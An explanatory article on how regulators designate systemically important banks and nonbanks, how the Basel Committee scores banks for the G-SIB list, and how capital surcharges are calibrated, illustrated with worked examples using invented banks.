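# Designating systemically important financial institutions and setting extra requirements for them

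## What does it mean to call a financial institution systemically important?

A systemically important financial institution, or SIFI, is a bank or other financial firm whose failure would damage the wider economy as well as its owners and lenders. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have publicly named such firms and made them meet requirements that other firms do not face. The official decision to classify a firm this way is called a designation. The best-known list covers global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of national authorities and standard-setters, publishes it each November. The 25 November 2026 edition lists 29 banks, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026).

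The lists exist to contain systemic risk, which is the risk that one firm's distress, or a shock that hits many firms together, disrupts the financial system badly enough to harm the wider economy. The Financial Stability Board's *Policy Measures to Address Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2011) defines SIFIs as institutions whose distress or disorderly failure would cause "significant disruption to the wider financial system and economic activity" because of their size, complexity and interconnectedness. The definition covers how much damage a failure would do, not how likely it is, so it can include a cautious, profitable bank and exclude a small, reckless lender.

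When such a firm was failing, governments had usually rescued it with public money. The FSB objected that rescues strain public finances and distort private incentives, a problem economists call moral hazard. Lenders who expect a rescue have little reason to ask what a bank does with their money, so the bank can borrow cheaply and take bigger risks.

### Bank capital in one small balance sheet

Most of the extra requirements concern capital, the part of a bank's funding that it never has to pay back, chiefly its shareholders' money. Banks lend this money out along with the rest of their funding, though newcomers tend to think it is set aside.

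A hypothetical bank has assets of 100, funded by 70 from depositors, 24 from investors who lent to it (6 of it as long-term bonds), and 6 from shareholders. If business borrowers default on loans worth 4, the bank's assets fall to 96. It still owes 94, so the shareholders' stake drops to 2 and nobody else loses anything. If the defaults reach 7, the bank has assets of 93 but owes 94, so it is insolvent.

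Regulators measure capital against assets adjusted for risk, since a government bond is less likely to default than a loan to a restaurant. They multiply the value of each asset by a risk weight and add up the results to get risk-weighted assets. The weights here are simplified.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 50 | 50% | 25 |
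| Business loans | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| Total | 100 | | 55 |

Common equity tier 1 (CET1) is the highest-quality capital. It consists mainly of shareholders' equity and retained earnings, and it absorbs losses first. This bank's CET1 ratio is 6 divided by 55, or 10.9%.

Basel III, the international rulebook for bank capital, sets a minimum CET1 ratio of 4.5% and adds a buffer of 2.5% for all banks. A bank that falls below the minimum risks losing its licence, whereas a bank that dips into its buffer stays open but must restrict dividends and bonuses until it has rebuilt the buffer. The G-SIB surcharge increases the buffer. With a surcharge of 2%, the invented bank needs 9% of 55, or 4.95, compared with 3.85 for an otherwise identical bank without the surcharge. It has 6, so it can lose about 1 before the restrictions begin.

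### How one failure reaches other firms

A financial institution's failure spreads most directly through its counterparties, the firms that lent to it or had contracts with it. Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund whose investors treated it much like a bank account, held $785 million of Lehman's debt. Within a day the fund could no longer value its shares at the promised one dollar, and investors rushed to withdraw from similar funds, which lent to banks and companies across the economy.

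American International Group (AIG), an insurer, threatened its counterparties in another way. It had sold banks credit default swaps on large amounts of mortgage-related debt. These contracts pay out if a bond or similar security defaults. As the debt lost value and AIG's credit rating fell, the banks could demand collateral that AIG did not have. On 16 September the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. The loan kept AIG out of bankruptcy, so the damage a bankruptcy would have done can only be estimated. Officials face the same difficulty when deciding whether to designate an institution, because they must estimate the damage from a failure they are trying to prevent.

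Losses also spread through forced sales, even between firms that have no dealings with each other. Suppose the invented bank loses 2 on its business loans. Its capital falls to 4, its risk-weighted assets to 53 and its ratio to 7.5%. To get back to 10.9% by selling business loans alone, it must sell about 16 of them, which is eight times the loss and more than half of the loans it has left. If many banks sell similar assets in the same week, prices drop, and every other holder of those assets has to record a loss. Some of those holders will then have to sell as well.

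A firm may also be systemically important because it supplies a service that its customers cannot quickly get elsewhere. Hedge funds that had left their securities with Lehman's London brokerage could not get them back after the bankruptcy, whether or not Lehman owed them money. The FSB's first list included Bank of New York Mellon and State Street, whose loans alone would understate their importance because their main business is to safeguard securities and settle trades for other investors.

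### From the G20 to the first list

At their Pittsburgh summit in September 2009, leaders of the G20, the group of major economies, agreed in their closing statement that the biggest international firms should face rules "commensurate with the cost of their failure" (G20, 2009). That phrase expresses the main idea of the whole regime, that requirements should rise with the harm a firm could do to others. The leaders also endorsed a charter for the FSB (Financial Stability Board, 2009), which they had created that April by relaunching a weaker forum from 1999. The FSB promised to develop measures on systemically important institutions within 12 months.

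G20 leaders endorsed a framework for systemically important financial institutions in Seoul in late 2010, and on 4 November 2011 the FSB published the finished measures with a first list of 29 banks. Seventeen were European, eight American and three Japanese. Bank of China was the only Chinese bank on the first list, whereas the 2026 list has five. The FSB based that first list on data from the end of 2009, which was almost two years old by then.

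The Financial Stability Board designed its list of systemically important banks to change. In November 2012, its *2012 Update of Group of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2012) added two banks and removed three, leaving 28. The Financial Stability Board (2011) had announced with the first list that the capital surcharge would apply only from 2016, initially to the banks identified in November 2014. Regulators then phased it in until January 2019.

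Meanwhile, the United States had passed its own law, the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. Section 165 requires the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for large bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. Section 113 separately allows a new council of regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), to place a financial company that is not a bank holding company under Federal Reserve supervision. A company that FSOC has placed under this supervision is a nonbank SIFI. FSOC has used this power on four companies, including AIG.

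### Who decides what

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, made up of bank supervisors from many countries, wrote the scoring method for the global list. The FSB applies it in consultation with the Committee and national authorities, and publishes the result. National authorities can give banks orders under their own laws, but the Committee and the FSB cannot.

On the day the FSB published the 2026 list, for example, the French bank BNP Paribas (2026) announced that the French supervisor had notified it of a higher place in the ranking. The bank will need a surcharge of 2% of risk-weighted assets from 1 January 2028. The same supervisor also classes BNP Paribas as important within Europe, with a separate buffer that will reach 2% on the same date. Only the higher of the two requirements applies.

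The Treasury Secretary chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), whose members include the federal financial regulators, state regulators and an insurance expert appointed by the President, according to the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026). FSOC decides whether the Federal Reserve should supervise a nonbank, and the Federal Reserve then writes and enforces the standards.

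### What follows from designation

National authorities apply four main requirements to a G-SIB, which the Financial Stability Board (2025) set out with its list for that year.

The first is the surcharge, which the Basel Committee sets by sorting banks by score into bands called buckets, each with its own rate. The 2011 scale ran from 1% to 2.5%, plus an empty top bucket of 3.5% to discourage banks from growing into it, which is still empty fifteen years later. A bank that moves up has until the January fourteen months after the list is published to meet the higher surcharge, while a reduction takes effect at once unless the national authority delays it. In 2026 only two banks moved, with BNP Paribas going up and Japan's Mitsubishi UFJ dropping to a 1% surcharge, as Walker reported in *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (2026).

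A higher surcharge can also raise a bank's required leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures without risk weights. BNP Paribas expects its leverage requirement to rise from 3.85% to 4.10% in 2028 if its classification holds in 2027 and the supervisor leaves another component of the requirement unchanged.

Total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC) includes debt that authorities can cancel or turn into equity when a bank fails. If the invented bank loses 8, its assets fall to 92 while it still owes 94. If its 6 of long-term bonds count as TLAC, the authorities can cancel the existing shares, cancel 2 of the bonds to cover the shortfall and convert the other 4 into new shares. The bank then owes 88 against assets of 92. It has capital again, the former bondholders own it, and neither depositors nor taxpayers have paid.

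That operation has to happen over a weekend, in several countries at once, so G-SIBs must also have resolution plans. Resolution is the official procedure for winding down or restructuring a failing bank outside ordinary bankruptcy. For each G-SIB, a group of senior regulators reviews whether the plan would work. Capital alone is not enough, because a bank can come out of resolution solvent and still run out of cash if frightened depositors withdraw their money. The 2011 promise that a large bank could fail in an orderly way therefore depends partly on public funding, but the Financial Stability Board found that few of its member jurisdictions had arranged in advance a source that could credibly meet a large bank's needs.

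The fourth requirement is closer supervision. Supervisors expect more of a G-SIB's governance, internal controls and risk management, and they expect it to be able to total its exposures across the whole group. A bank cannot tell its supervisor whether it is safe if it cannot quickly work out how much a failing counterparty owes it.

In the United States, the standards under section 165 overlap with these. The Federal Reserve must set capital, liquidity, risk-management and resolution-plan requirements for the companies covered, and limit how concentrated their exposures may be. It may add other requirements, such as limits on short-term debt. It may also substitute similarly strict controls where bank-style capital rules do not suit a nonbank's business, such as asset management.

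### Three ways to designate, and two targets

The simplest way to choose firms is to set a size threshold in law. Section 165 originally covered bank holding companies with $50 billion or more in assets, which was still the threshold in the U.S. Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies* (2017). Congress raised it in 2018, and the U.S. Code now sets it at $250 billion, although the Federal Reserve may extend particular standards to companies with $100 billion or more. With a fixed threshold, no one has to vote on individual firms, and each firm knows whether it is covered. But assets are a crude measure of the harm a failure would do, and the fivefold increase suggests that the original figure had little scientific basis.

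The Basel Committee's formula scores banks on size and other factors, including their complexity and their connections with other institutions. The Financial Stability Board committed to publishing the method and data so that banks and investors could reproduce the result. A formula treats similar banks alike, but it covers only what its designers chose to measure, and a bank that knows the formula can take steps to lower its score.

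FSOC uses case-by-case judgement for nonbanks. Under the U.S. Code's *Council authority* and the section that follows it, the test is whether a company's material financial distress, or the nature, scale or mix of its activities, "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". At least two-thirds of the voting members then serving must agree, including the Treasury Secretary. The law lists ten factors for them to consider, including the company's borrowing, its reliance on short-term funding and how far other regulators already oversee it, plus any other risk-related factor they find appropriate. Because the law sets no weights or pass mark, FSOC can respond to a danger that no formula anticipated. But it must also defend each decision on its own facts, and members appointed by a new president may weigh the same facts differently.

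All three methods lead to extra rules for particular firms, which is called the entity-based approach. Under the alternative, an activities-based approach, regulators apply rules to a risky product or practice, whichever firm engages in it. After the 2008 run on money market funds, for example, a regulator could have put the largest fund companies under special supervision (entity-based) or required every money market fund to hold more cash (activities-based). FSOC can designate companies, and it can also recommend that an industry's regulators tighten their standards for an activity that could spread losses through the financial system.

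Designating firms and regulating activities overlap, since FSOC may designate a company because of its activities. They differ in who must follow the resulting rules. A rule for one firm can account for everything that firm does, including how its businesses might fail together, but its competitors may continue the same practice. A rule for an activity applies to the competitors too, though it does less about a firm like AIG, where the danger came from how much risk had built up in one company.

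## How is a bank scored for the global list?

A bank's score is roughly its share of the world's large-scale banking, averaged over thirteen measures. The Basel Committee's international rulebook sets out the method in standard SCO40, *Global systemically important banks*, and the calculation is simple enough to follow in a spreadsheet. A bank that scores at least 130 normally goes on the list, and higher scores bring higher surcharges.

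The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely it is to fail, so a bank can't lower its score by making safer loans or raising more capital. The score falls only if the bank becomes smaller, simpler or less connected to other firms, or if its competitors grow.

### The sample

Since the score is a share, it depends on which banks make up the total. The sample consists of the 75 largest banks by total exposures, any others that were on the previous year's list, and any that national supervisors choose to add. The sample for the end-2024 data included 19 Chinese banks and 12 American ones, according to the Basel Committee's data page, *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*.

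Banks outside the sample with exposures above €200 billion must publish the same figures, but the Committee does not score these banks or include their figures in the totals. A proposal to raise that threshold to €350 billion could exempt 24 banks, about 60% of this group, from the reporting requirement (Walker, 2026, *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*).

The Committee expresses shares in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, so the scores for the whole sample add up to 10,000. With 75 of the world's largest banks in the sample, the average score is about 133, which is close to the cut-off of 130. Most of the banks score below the cut-off because a few very large ones account for so much of the total.

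### What the indicators measure

The thirteen indicators fall into five categories, each worth 20% of the score.

Size has a single indicator, total exposures. This is the bank's assets plus items such as derivatives and undrawn credit lines, without risk weights. The Committee reasons that other banks would struggle to replace a very large bank's business quickly, and that its failure would damage confidence more.

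Cross-border activity covers the bank's claims and liabilities outside its home country. More authorities have to coordinate when a bank with a wider international reach fails.

Interconnectedness covers what the bank has lent to or invested in other financial institutions, what it owes them, and the securities it has issued.

Substitutability measures how hard it would be for customers to get the same service elsewhere. The score is based on the securities a bank safeguards for investors (assets under custody), the payments it makes, the new shares and bonds it helps companies sell (underwriting), and its trading volume. Underwriting and trading volume each carry half the weight of the other two measures, because underwriting covers the market for new securities and trading volume covers the market for existing ones.

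Complexity is a proxy for how much time and money it would take to wind down a bank. The first indicator is the face value of the bank's over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts that two parties negotiate directly instead of trading on an exchange. The second is its Level 3 assets, whose value the bank has to estimate because they have no observable market price. The third is the securities it holds for trading or classes as available for sale.

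### One bank worked through

For each indicator, the Committee converts the bank's amount to euros and calculates:

indicator score = bank's amount ÷ sample total × 10,000

It averages the indicator scores within each category, using the half weights for underwriting and trading volume, and then averages the five category scores. The table shows this calculation for an invented international bank, using the real sample totals for end-2024. Amounts are in billions of euros.

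| Category | Indicator | Weight | Invented bank | Sample total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 20% | 2,000 | 112,282 | 178 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims | 10% | 700 | 26,525 | 264 |
| | Liabilities | 10% | 600 | 21,778 | 276 |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system | 6.67% | 250 | 11,305 | 221 |
| | Liabilities within the financial system | 6.67% | 240 | 11,117 | 216 |
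| | Securities outstanding | 6.67% | 350 | 20,204 | 173 |
| Substitutability | Assets under custody | 6.67% | 3,000 | 227,864 | 132 |
| | Payments | 6.67% | 70,000 | 3,448,906 | 203 |
| | Underwriting | 3.33% | 200 | 9,105 | 220 |
| | Trading volume | 3.33% | 9,871 | 493,546 | 200 |
| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives | 6.67% | 20,000 | 715,872 | 279 |
| | Level 3 assets | 6.67% | 20 | 756 | 265 |
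| | Trading and available-for-sale securities | 6.67% | 130 | 4,445 | 292 |

(The Committee publishes trading volume as two totals, one for fixed income and one for equities and other securities. The invented bank has 2% of each.)

The category scores are 178 for size, 270 for cross-border activity, 203 for interconnectedness, 181 for substitutability and 279 for complexity. Their average is 222.3, which the Committee would round to 222. That puts the bank in bucket 1, with a surcharge of 1%. If it has risk-weighted assets of €700 billion, it needs €7 billion of extra CET1 capital.

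Eight more points would move the bank to bucket 2 and raise its requirement to €10.5 billion. It could most easily gain those points by accident through Level 3 assets, because the whole sample holds only €756 billion of them. An extra €1 billion adds about 0.9 points, roughly fifty times as much as an extra €1 billion of ordinary domestic loans. About €9 billion more, less than half a percent of the bank's total exposures, would therefore move it up.

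### The cap on substitutability

A few banks dominate custody and payments, and their substitutability scores can be very high. In 2013 the Committee found that the category was affecting these banks' results more than intended, so it capped the category score at 500.

A custody bank with 25% of the sample's assets under custody, 8% of its payments, and 1% each of its underwriting and trading volume would have a substitutability score of 1,133. If it averaged 60 in the other four categories, its overall score would be 275, which falls in bucket 2. Because the substitutability score is capped at 500, its overall score would instead be 148, which falls in bucket 1.

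However, the cap removes the incentive to shrink. This specialist could halve or double its custody business and its substitutability score would still be 500. In the version of the standard in force from January 2021, the Committee committed to using its next review to look for an alternative that would let it remove the cap, but the cap still applies.

### The buckets and the 2026 list

Each bucket is 100 points wide. The percentages come from separate work on how much safer these banks need to be than others.

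| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks on the November 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
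| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Bank of Communications, BNY Mellon, Deutsche Bank, Groupe BPCE, ING, Mitsubishi UFJ (MUFG), Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto-Dominion, Wells Fargo |

The list has the same 29 banks as in 2024 and 2025. BNP Paribas and MUFG, the two that changed buckets, both started in bucket 2. BNP Paribas already had a CET1 ratio of 12.91% in September 2026 and said it was well above its requirements, so the extra half a percentage point is unlikely to make it raise new capital from investors.

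The list changed slightly more in 2025. The FSB (2025) announced that Bank of America and ICBC had risen to bucket 3 and Deutsche Bank had fallen to bucket 1. ICBC was the first Chinese bank to reach bucket 3, according to *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) in the Chinese-language business outlet 第一财经.

In both years, the FSB said the complexity category contributed most to the changes in scores, as the worked example would suggest. Banks can change their holdings of derivatives and hard-to-value assets much faster than they can change the size of their loan books, and the sample total for Level 3 assets is small.

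### Where judgement comes in

Supervisors can override the formula by adding a bank that scores below 130 or by putting a bank in a different bucket from the one its score implies. The standard's requirements for this are strict, and overrides are meant to be rare. The evidence must be documented and verifiable, and it must concern the damage a failure would do, so a supervisor can't justify a lower bucket on the grounds that a bank is well run or that its home country has good resolution laws. A major restructuring that the indicators do not yet reflect would be a legitimate reason.

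After the Committee calculates the scores, national supervisors propose adjustments, the Committee makes recommendations, and the FSB and national authorities make the final decisions. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower the requirement than to raise it, while foreign supervisors need a stronger case to raise it. The Committee justifies this by saying that it sets minimum standards. The rule also seems a sensible precaution against supervisors favouring their own banks or burdening foreign competitors.

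The most systematic use of judgement concerns the European banking union, in which the European Central Bank supervises the largest banks and a common authority handles their resolution. The formula counts a French bank's loan in Italy as cross-border but a New York bank's loan in California as domestic, and European banks had long complained about this. The Committee counted cross-border business because failures that span countries are harder to manage, and the union was meant to make failures inside it easier to manage.

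In May 2022 the Basel Committee agreed, as a compromise, to calculate a second score for each G-SIB based in the union. This score gives the bank 66% of the reduction it would get if all its exposures within the union were treated as domestic. For example, if a bank scores 340 but would score 310 with those exposures treated as domestic, its score falls by about 20 points instead of 30. Its second score of about 320 puts it in bucket 2 instead of bucket 3. The adjustment can change a bank's bucket but can't take it off the list, and it doesn't affect banks based elsewhere.

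Partial credit seems reasonable because the banking union was incomplete and had no common deposit insurance at the time. But the 66% figure was negotiated, and it is hard to see how anyone could have derived it from the damage a bank's failure would do.

### Why these criteria

The main alternative was to estimate a bank's systemic importance from market prices, using how its share price moves with the rest of the market, especially on bad days. The Committee rejected this approach because it considered a broad set of indicators more robust than the available models or methods that rely on a few market variables. It also wanted a relatively simple method that covered many aspects of a bank's importance.

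There are practical reasons to score banks from published figures rather than share prices. Several banks in the sample, including Crédit Mutuel in France and DZ Bank in Germany, belong to cooperative groups and have no publicly traded shares to analyse. Share prices may also reflect investors' hopes of a rescue, which is the problem the regime is supposed to solve. And a bank can see from the published figures which of its activities raise its score, but it can do little about a correlation in share prices.

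The drawback is that the data are old. The 2026 list mostly uses figures from the end of 2025, two years before any higher surcharge applies. Market prices would reflect a sudden change much sooner, which makes them more useful as a check on the list than as a basis for it.

The standard gives each category a weight of 20% without deriving that figure, most likely because nobody had a convincing way to estimate how much damage comes through each channel. Large failures are rare, and governments usually step in before the full damage occurs. Equal weights are easy to defend in a negotiation between countries whose banks have different strengths, because nobody has the evidence to justify another split.

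The Committee has kept this basic structure through two rounds of revision. Besides the 2013 cap, it fixed the cut-off and bucket boundaries using end-2012 data so that banks would know what to aim for.

In July 2018 the Committee added trading volume as a thirteenth indicator and moved half of underwriting's weight to it. It also changed the definition of the cross-border indicators (Mondaq, 2018) and extended several others to include banks' insurance subsidiaries. The Committee planned to use the new version from 2021 but postponed it by a year during the pandemic, so the changes first applied to end-2021 data.

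A third round is under way. On 16 October 2026, the Basel Committee (2026) opened a consultation on reviewing the method and published final rules to stop banks from manipulating their indicators around reporting dates.

### A bank's score can change when the bank does not

If every other bank in the sample shrank by 4%, the invented bank's score would rise from 222 to 231 and it would move to bucket 2, even if it made no new loans. More often, the banking sector grows and an unchanged bank's score falls. Total exposures in the sample rose from €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024, so the size score of a bank that stayed at €2 trillion would have fallen from 302 to 178.

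The Basel Committee notes that when one bank corrects its data, the score of every bank in the sample changes, although such corrections have typically been too small to move any bank to another bucket.

This objection is more serious when applied to the system as a whole. If all large banks doubled their derivatives and their lending to one another, every score would stay the same. The formula ranks banks against one another but doesn't measure whether the whole system has become more fragile.

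Defenders of relative scores can reasonably reply that if fixed amounts replaced shares, inflation and ordinary economic growth would push more banks over the threshold each year, and regulators would have to keep adjusting it. A bank of a given size is also probably easier to replace when its competitors are larger. But this defence is stronger for size and custody than for interconnectedness. If a bank that owes other institutions €240 billion fails, its creditors' losses are no smaller because other banks have also borrowed more. Other rules, such as the general capital requirements, therefore have to deal with growing risk across the whole system.

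### Exchange rates

The Committee converts every bank's figures to euros at the 31 December rate. Each bank's share of the total would be the same in dollars or yen, but it depends on how banks' home currencies move against one another.

Suppose the invented bank does all its business in dollars, banks with dollar balance sheets make up a fifth of the sample, and the dollar rises by 10% against every other currency. The bank's amounts rise by 10% but the sample totals rise by only 2%, so the exchange rate alone raises its score from 222 to 240 and moves it into bucket 2.

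A similar effect may explain part of a recent change at the top of the rankings. In the 2026 assessment, Chinese banks' combined score passed that of American banks for the first time, as American scores fell in size and substitutability, Mok (2026) reported in *China overtakes US in aggregate bank systemic scores*. The dollar lost more than a tenth of its value against the euro during 2025 and also fell against the yuan, so American banks could have grown in dollars and still lost points.

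Averaging the exchange rate over the year would be less arbitrary than using the rate on one particular day. A stronger currency arguably makes a bank more important to the rest of the world, since its debts are worth more to foreign creditors, but that is a poor reason for using a single day's rate.

The fourteen-month delay before a higher surcharge applies already limits the harm from temporary currency swings. If a swing moves a bank up one November and the next list moves it back down, the bank never has to meet the higher requirement. But a lasting shift in exchange rates could mean billions in capital for a bank near a boundary.

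### Equal weights without equal influence

*Pitfalls in Systemic-Risk Scoring* (2019), by Sylvain Benoit, Christophe Hurlin and Christophe Pérignon, uses data on 119 banks to criticise the scoring method. A category in which banks' scores differ widely affects the final ranking more than one in which they are similar, even if both have the same weight.

Three invented banks and two categories are enough to show this.

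| | Size | Substitutability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 150 | 450 | 300 |
| Bank B | 170 | 250 | 210 |
| Bank C | 190 | 50 | 120 |

Bank C is the largest and Bank A the smallest, but Bank A ranks highest and Bank C lowest. Substitutability determines the ranking because its scores are ten times as spread out. Benoit and colleagues proposed dividing each category's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of spread, before averaging. In this example, all three banks would then tie.

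They also objected to the cap, which treats the symptom in one category and leaves banks above 500 with no reason to cut back.

The best argument against standardising the scores is that a wide spread may reflect real differences between banks. If a few banks hold most of the world's securities in custody, then custody does separate the irreplaceable banks from the rest, and a method that shrinks the difference would miss it. A standardised score would also be harder to check, because it would no longer be a simple share of the market.

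The Committee in effect acknowledged the problem in 2013, when it introduced the cap because one category was having more effect than its 20% weight suggested. Whether custody counts for more than size should depend on how much damage each kind of failure would do, but at present it depends partly on how unevenly each line of business is spread across banks.

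## How is the size of the capital surcharge worked out?

The Basel Committee set the surcharges of 1% to 3.5% by judgement in 2011, after comparing several rough estimates. It relied mainly on the expected-impact approach, under which the probability of a bank failing, multiplied by the harm its failure would do, should be the same for a large bank as for an ordinary one. A bank whose failure would do twice the harm should therefore be half as likely to fail.

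To turn this principle into a capital requirement, regulators need to know how much capital it takes to halve a bank's chance of failing. The Federal Reserve's July 2015 white paper, *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge*, gives a detailed calculation.

### From past losses to a formula

The Federal Reserve collected the annual returns of the 50 largest American bank holding companies from 1987 to 2014, expressed each as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, and fitted a curve to the worst 5% of them:

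return = 2.18 × ln(x) − 4.36

Here x is the percentage of returns that were at least as bad as a given return, and ln is the natural logarithm. When x is 1, the return is −4.36%, so a large bank had about a 1% chance of losing at least 4.36% of its risk-weighted assets in a year. When x is 0.5, the loss is 5.87%. Halving the likelihood adds about 1.5 percentage points to the loss anywhere on the curve, so a bank needs about 1.5 points more capital to halve its chance of failure.

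In other words, the chance of failure falls exponentially as capital rises. The next step is to compare the G-SIB with a reference bank, which is a large bank just short of systemic importance. Setting probability times harm equal for the two gives:

e^(−surcharge ÷ 2.18) = reference bank's harm ÷ G-SIB's harm

surcharge = 2.18 × ln(G-SIB's harm ÷ reference bank's harm)

A bank that would do twice the reference bank's harm needs a surcharge of 2.18 × 0.693, or 1.5%. A bank that would do four times the harm needs 3.0%. If each has risk-weighted assets of €700 billion, the surcharges come to about €11 billion and €21 billion of extra capital.

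The capital ratio at which a bank fails and the amount of capital ordinary banks hold both cancel out of the formula, but only because the curve is exponential. This is convenient because the failure ratio is hard to pin down, since a bank can lose its creditors' trust well before its capital runs out.

The Federal Reserve used the G-SIB score as its measure of harm and, for the version that follows the Basel Committee's method, gave the reference bank a score of 130. The invented bank from the previous section, with a score of 222, would need 2.18 × ln(222 ÷ 130), or about 1.2%. Its bucket requires 1%. The other buckets are similarly close to the formula:

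| Bucket | Score | Surcharge from the formula | Actual surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.1–3.4% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.6–3.1% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0–2.6% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.2–2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 130–229 | 0–1.2% | 1.0% |

This supports the surcharges less than it appears to, because the Basel Committee had settled its scale four years earlier and the Federal Reserve chose 130 partly to match that scale.

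The formula also implies that buckets should get wider as scores rise, because each extra half point of surcharge requires a larger increase in the score than the last. The Federal Reserve kept every bucket 100 points wide because it had few observations of very large losses and did not want the biggest banks to grow much without adding capital.

### How far the answer moves

The choice of reference bank affects the size of the surcharge most. The Federal Reserve considered four, and the table shows the surcharge each would have produced for the American banks with the highest and lowest G-SIB scores at the time. The ranges reflect statistical uncertainty about the slope, which could plausibly lie between 1.9 and 2.4.

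| Reference bank | Its score | JPMorgan Chase (473) | State Street (146) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank with $50 billion in assets | 3 | 9.6–12.4% | 7.4–9.6% |
| A bank with $250 billion in assets | 23 | 5.7–7.4% | 3.5–4.5% |
| The highest-scoring American bank that is not a G-SIB | 51 | 4.2–5.5% | 2.0–2.6% |
| A hypothetical bank at the cut-off | 130 | 2.5–3.2% | 0.2–0.3% |

The legal argument for the first option was that Congress had chosen $50 billion as the size at which stricter standards began. The Federal Reserve argued for the last option on the grounds that, with a lower reference score, a bank just under the cut-off, with no surcharge, could pose more expected harm than the G-SIBs above it. That supports putting the reference bank at the cut-off, but it doesn't determine where the cut-off should be. No American bank scored between 51 and 146, so a cut-off of 60 would have picked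 out the same eight banks but raised JPMorgan's surcharge under the formula from about 2.8% to about 4.5%. For its own second formula, method 2, the Federal Reserve put the cut-off near the bottom of the equivalent gap.

The loss history is also open to dispute. Government rescues in 2008 spared banks losses they would otherwise have recorded, and a bank that failed or was taken over dropped out of the data along with its final losses. Both gaps in the data make failure look less likely than it was. But most of the data predate the reforms that followed the crisis, and those reforms should make large losses rarer. The Federal Reserve couldn't measure either effect, so it assumed that they roughly cancelled out.

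Finally, the calculation assumes that a bank with twice the score would do twice the harm if it failed. The Federal Reserve thought this understated the harm from the largest banks, partly because a bigger forced sale pushes prices down further. If harm grew with the square of the score, every surcharge from the formula would double, and JPMorgan's would rise from about 2.8% to 5.6%.

The same assumption makes it harder to justify having a surcharge at all. Suppose two identical banks, each with a 1% chance of failing, merge into one whose failure would do twice the harm. If the merged bank also has a 1% chance of failing, the expected harm to the economy is the same as before the merger, yet the formula adds a surcharge of 1.5%. The extra capital makes sense if one large failure is worse than two smaller ones at different times, which is probably true because other banks can take over a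 small bank's customers more easily. But in that case harm grows faster than the score, and the formula's surcharges are too low.

### What the Basel Committee weighed in 2011

When the Basel Committee applied the expected-impact approach, it assumed that the failure of the highest-scoring bank would do three to five times as much harm as the failure of the reference bank. Using past losses, it calculated a maximum surcharge of between just under 2% and just over 2.5%.

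It then repeated the calculation with a Merton model, which estimates a bank's chance of failure from the level and volatility of its share price, and got about 5% to 8%. The choice between accounting losses and share prices mattered more than the disagreement over harm, because going from three times the harm to five added only 0.8 percentage points.

Another approach was to compare the long-run costs and benefits of capital for the whole economy. More capital makes crises rarer but may make loans more expensive. In an earlier study, the Committee found that the net benefit peaked at a CET1 ratio of 13% if crises do moderate permanent damage to output, and at 9% if they do no permanent damage.

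To get a surcharge from the 13% figure, the Committee divided it by 1.23, because Basel III produces larger risk-weighted assets than the older rules behind the study. It then subtracted the 7% that all banks must hold, which left about 3.5%. The Federal Reserve read the same study as supporting a surcharge of up to 6%, apparently by subtracting 7 from 13 without first dividing by 1.23.

Unlike the expected-impact approach, this method includes the cost of capital. But the study covered banks in general, and the Federal Reserve doubted that anyone could estimate the costs and benefits precisely enough to set a surcharge for an individual bank.

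The Committee also considered setting the surcharge to cancel the funding advantage a bank gets when lenders expect it to be rescued. Suppose this expectation saves the invented bank €420 million a year in interest, and a euro of equity costs the bank 6 cents a year more than a euro of debt. The bank would cancel the advantage by replacing €7 billion of debt, equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets, with equity. If equity costs only 3 cents more, the bank would need to replace €14 billion, or 2%. Economists disagree about the size of the saving and the cost of equity, and the Committee concluded that this method could serve at best as a cross-check.

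The models' estimates of the maximum surcharge ranged from 1% to 8%, with most around 2% to 4%. For the highest bucket that had banks in it, the Committee chose 2.5%, towards the lower end of that central range.

### Estimates that the surcharges are too low

In *Are Basel's Capital Surcharges for Global Systemically Important Banks Too Small?*, Federal Reserve economists Passmore and von Hafften (2017) recalculated the surcharges with three changes. They estimated the chance of failure from the worst returns between 2008 and 2013 of large banks in countries belonging to the Basel Committee or the European Union. They lowered the reference score from 130 to 52, where market-based measures of systemic importance gave them 95% confidence that no G-SIB would be mistaken for an ordinary bank. They also added a charge for banks that rely on uninsured short-term funding, which lenders can withdraw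 quickly in a panic.

Their results for banks with little short-term funding were:

| Score | Basel surcharge | Optimistic | Best estimate | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 7.75% | 12.75% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 3.25% | 7.0% | 12.25% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 6.25% | 11.25% |
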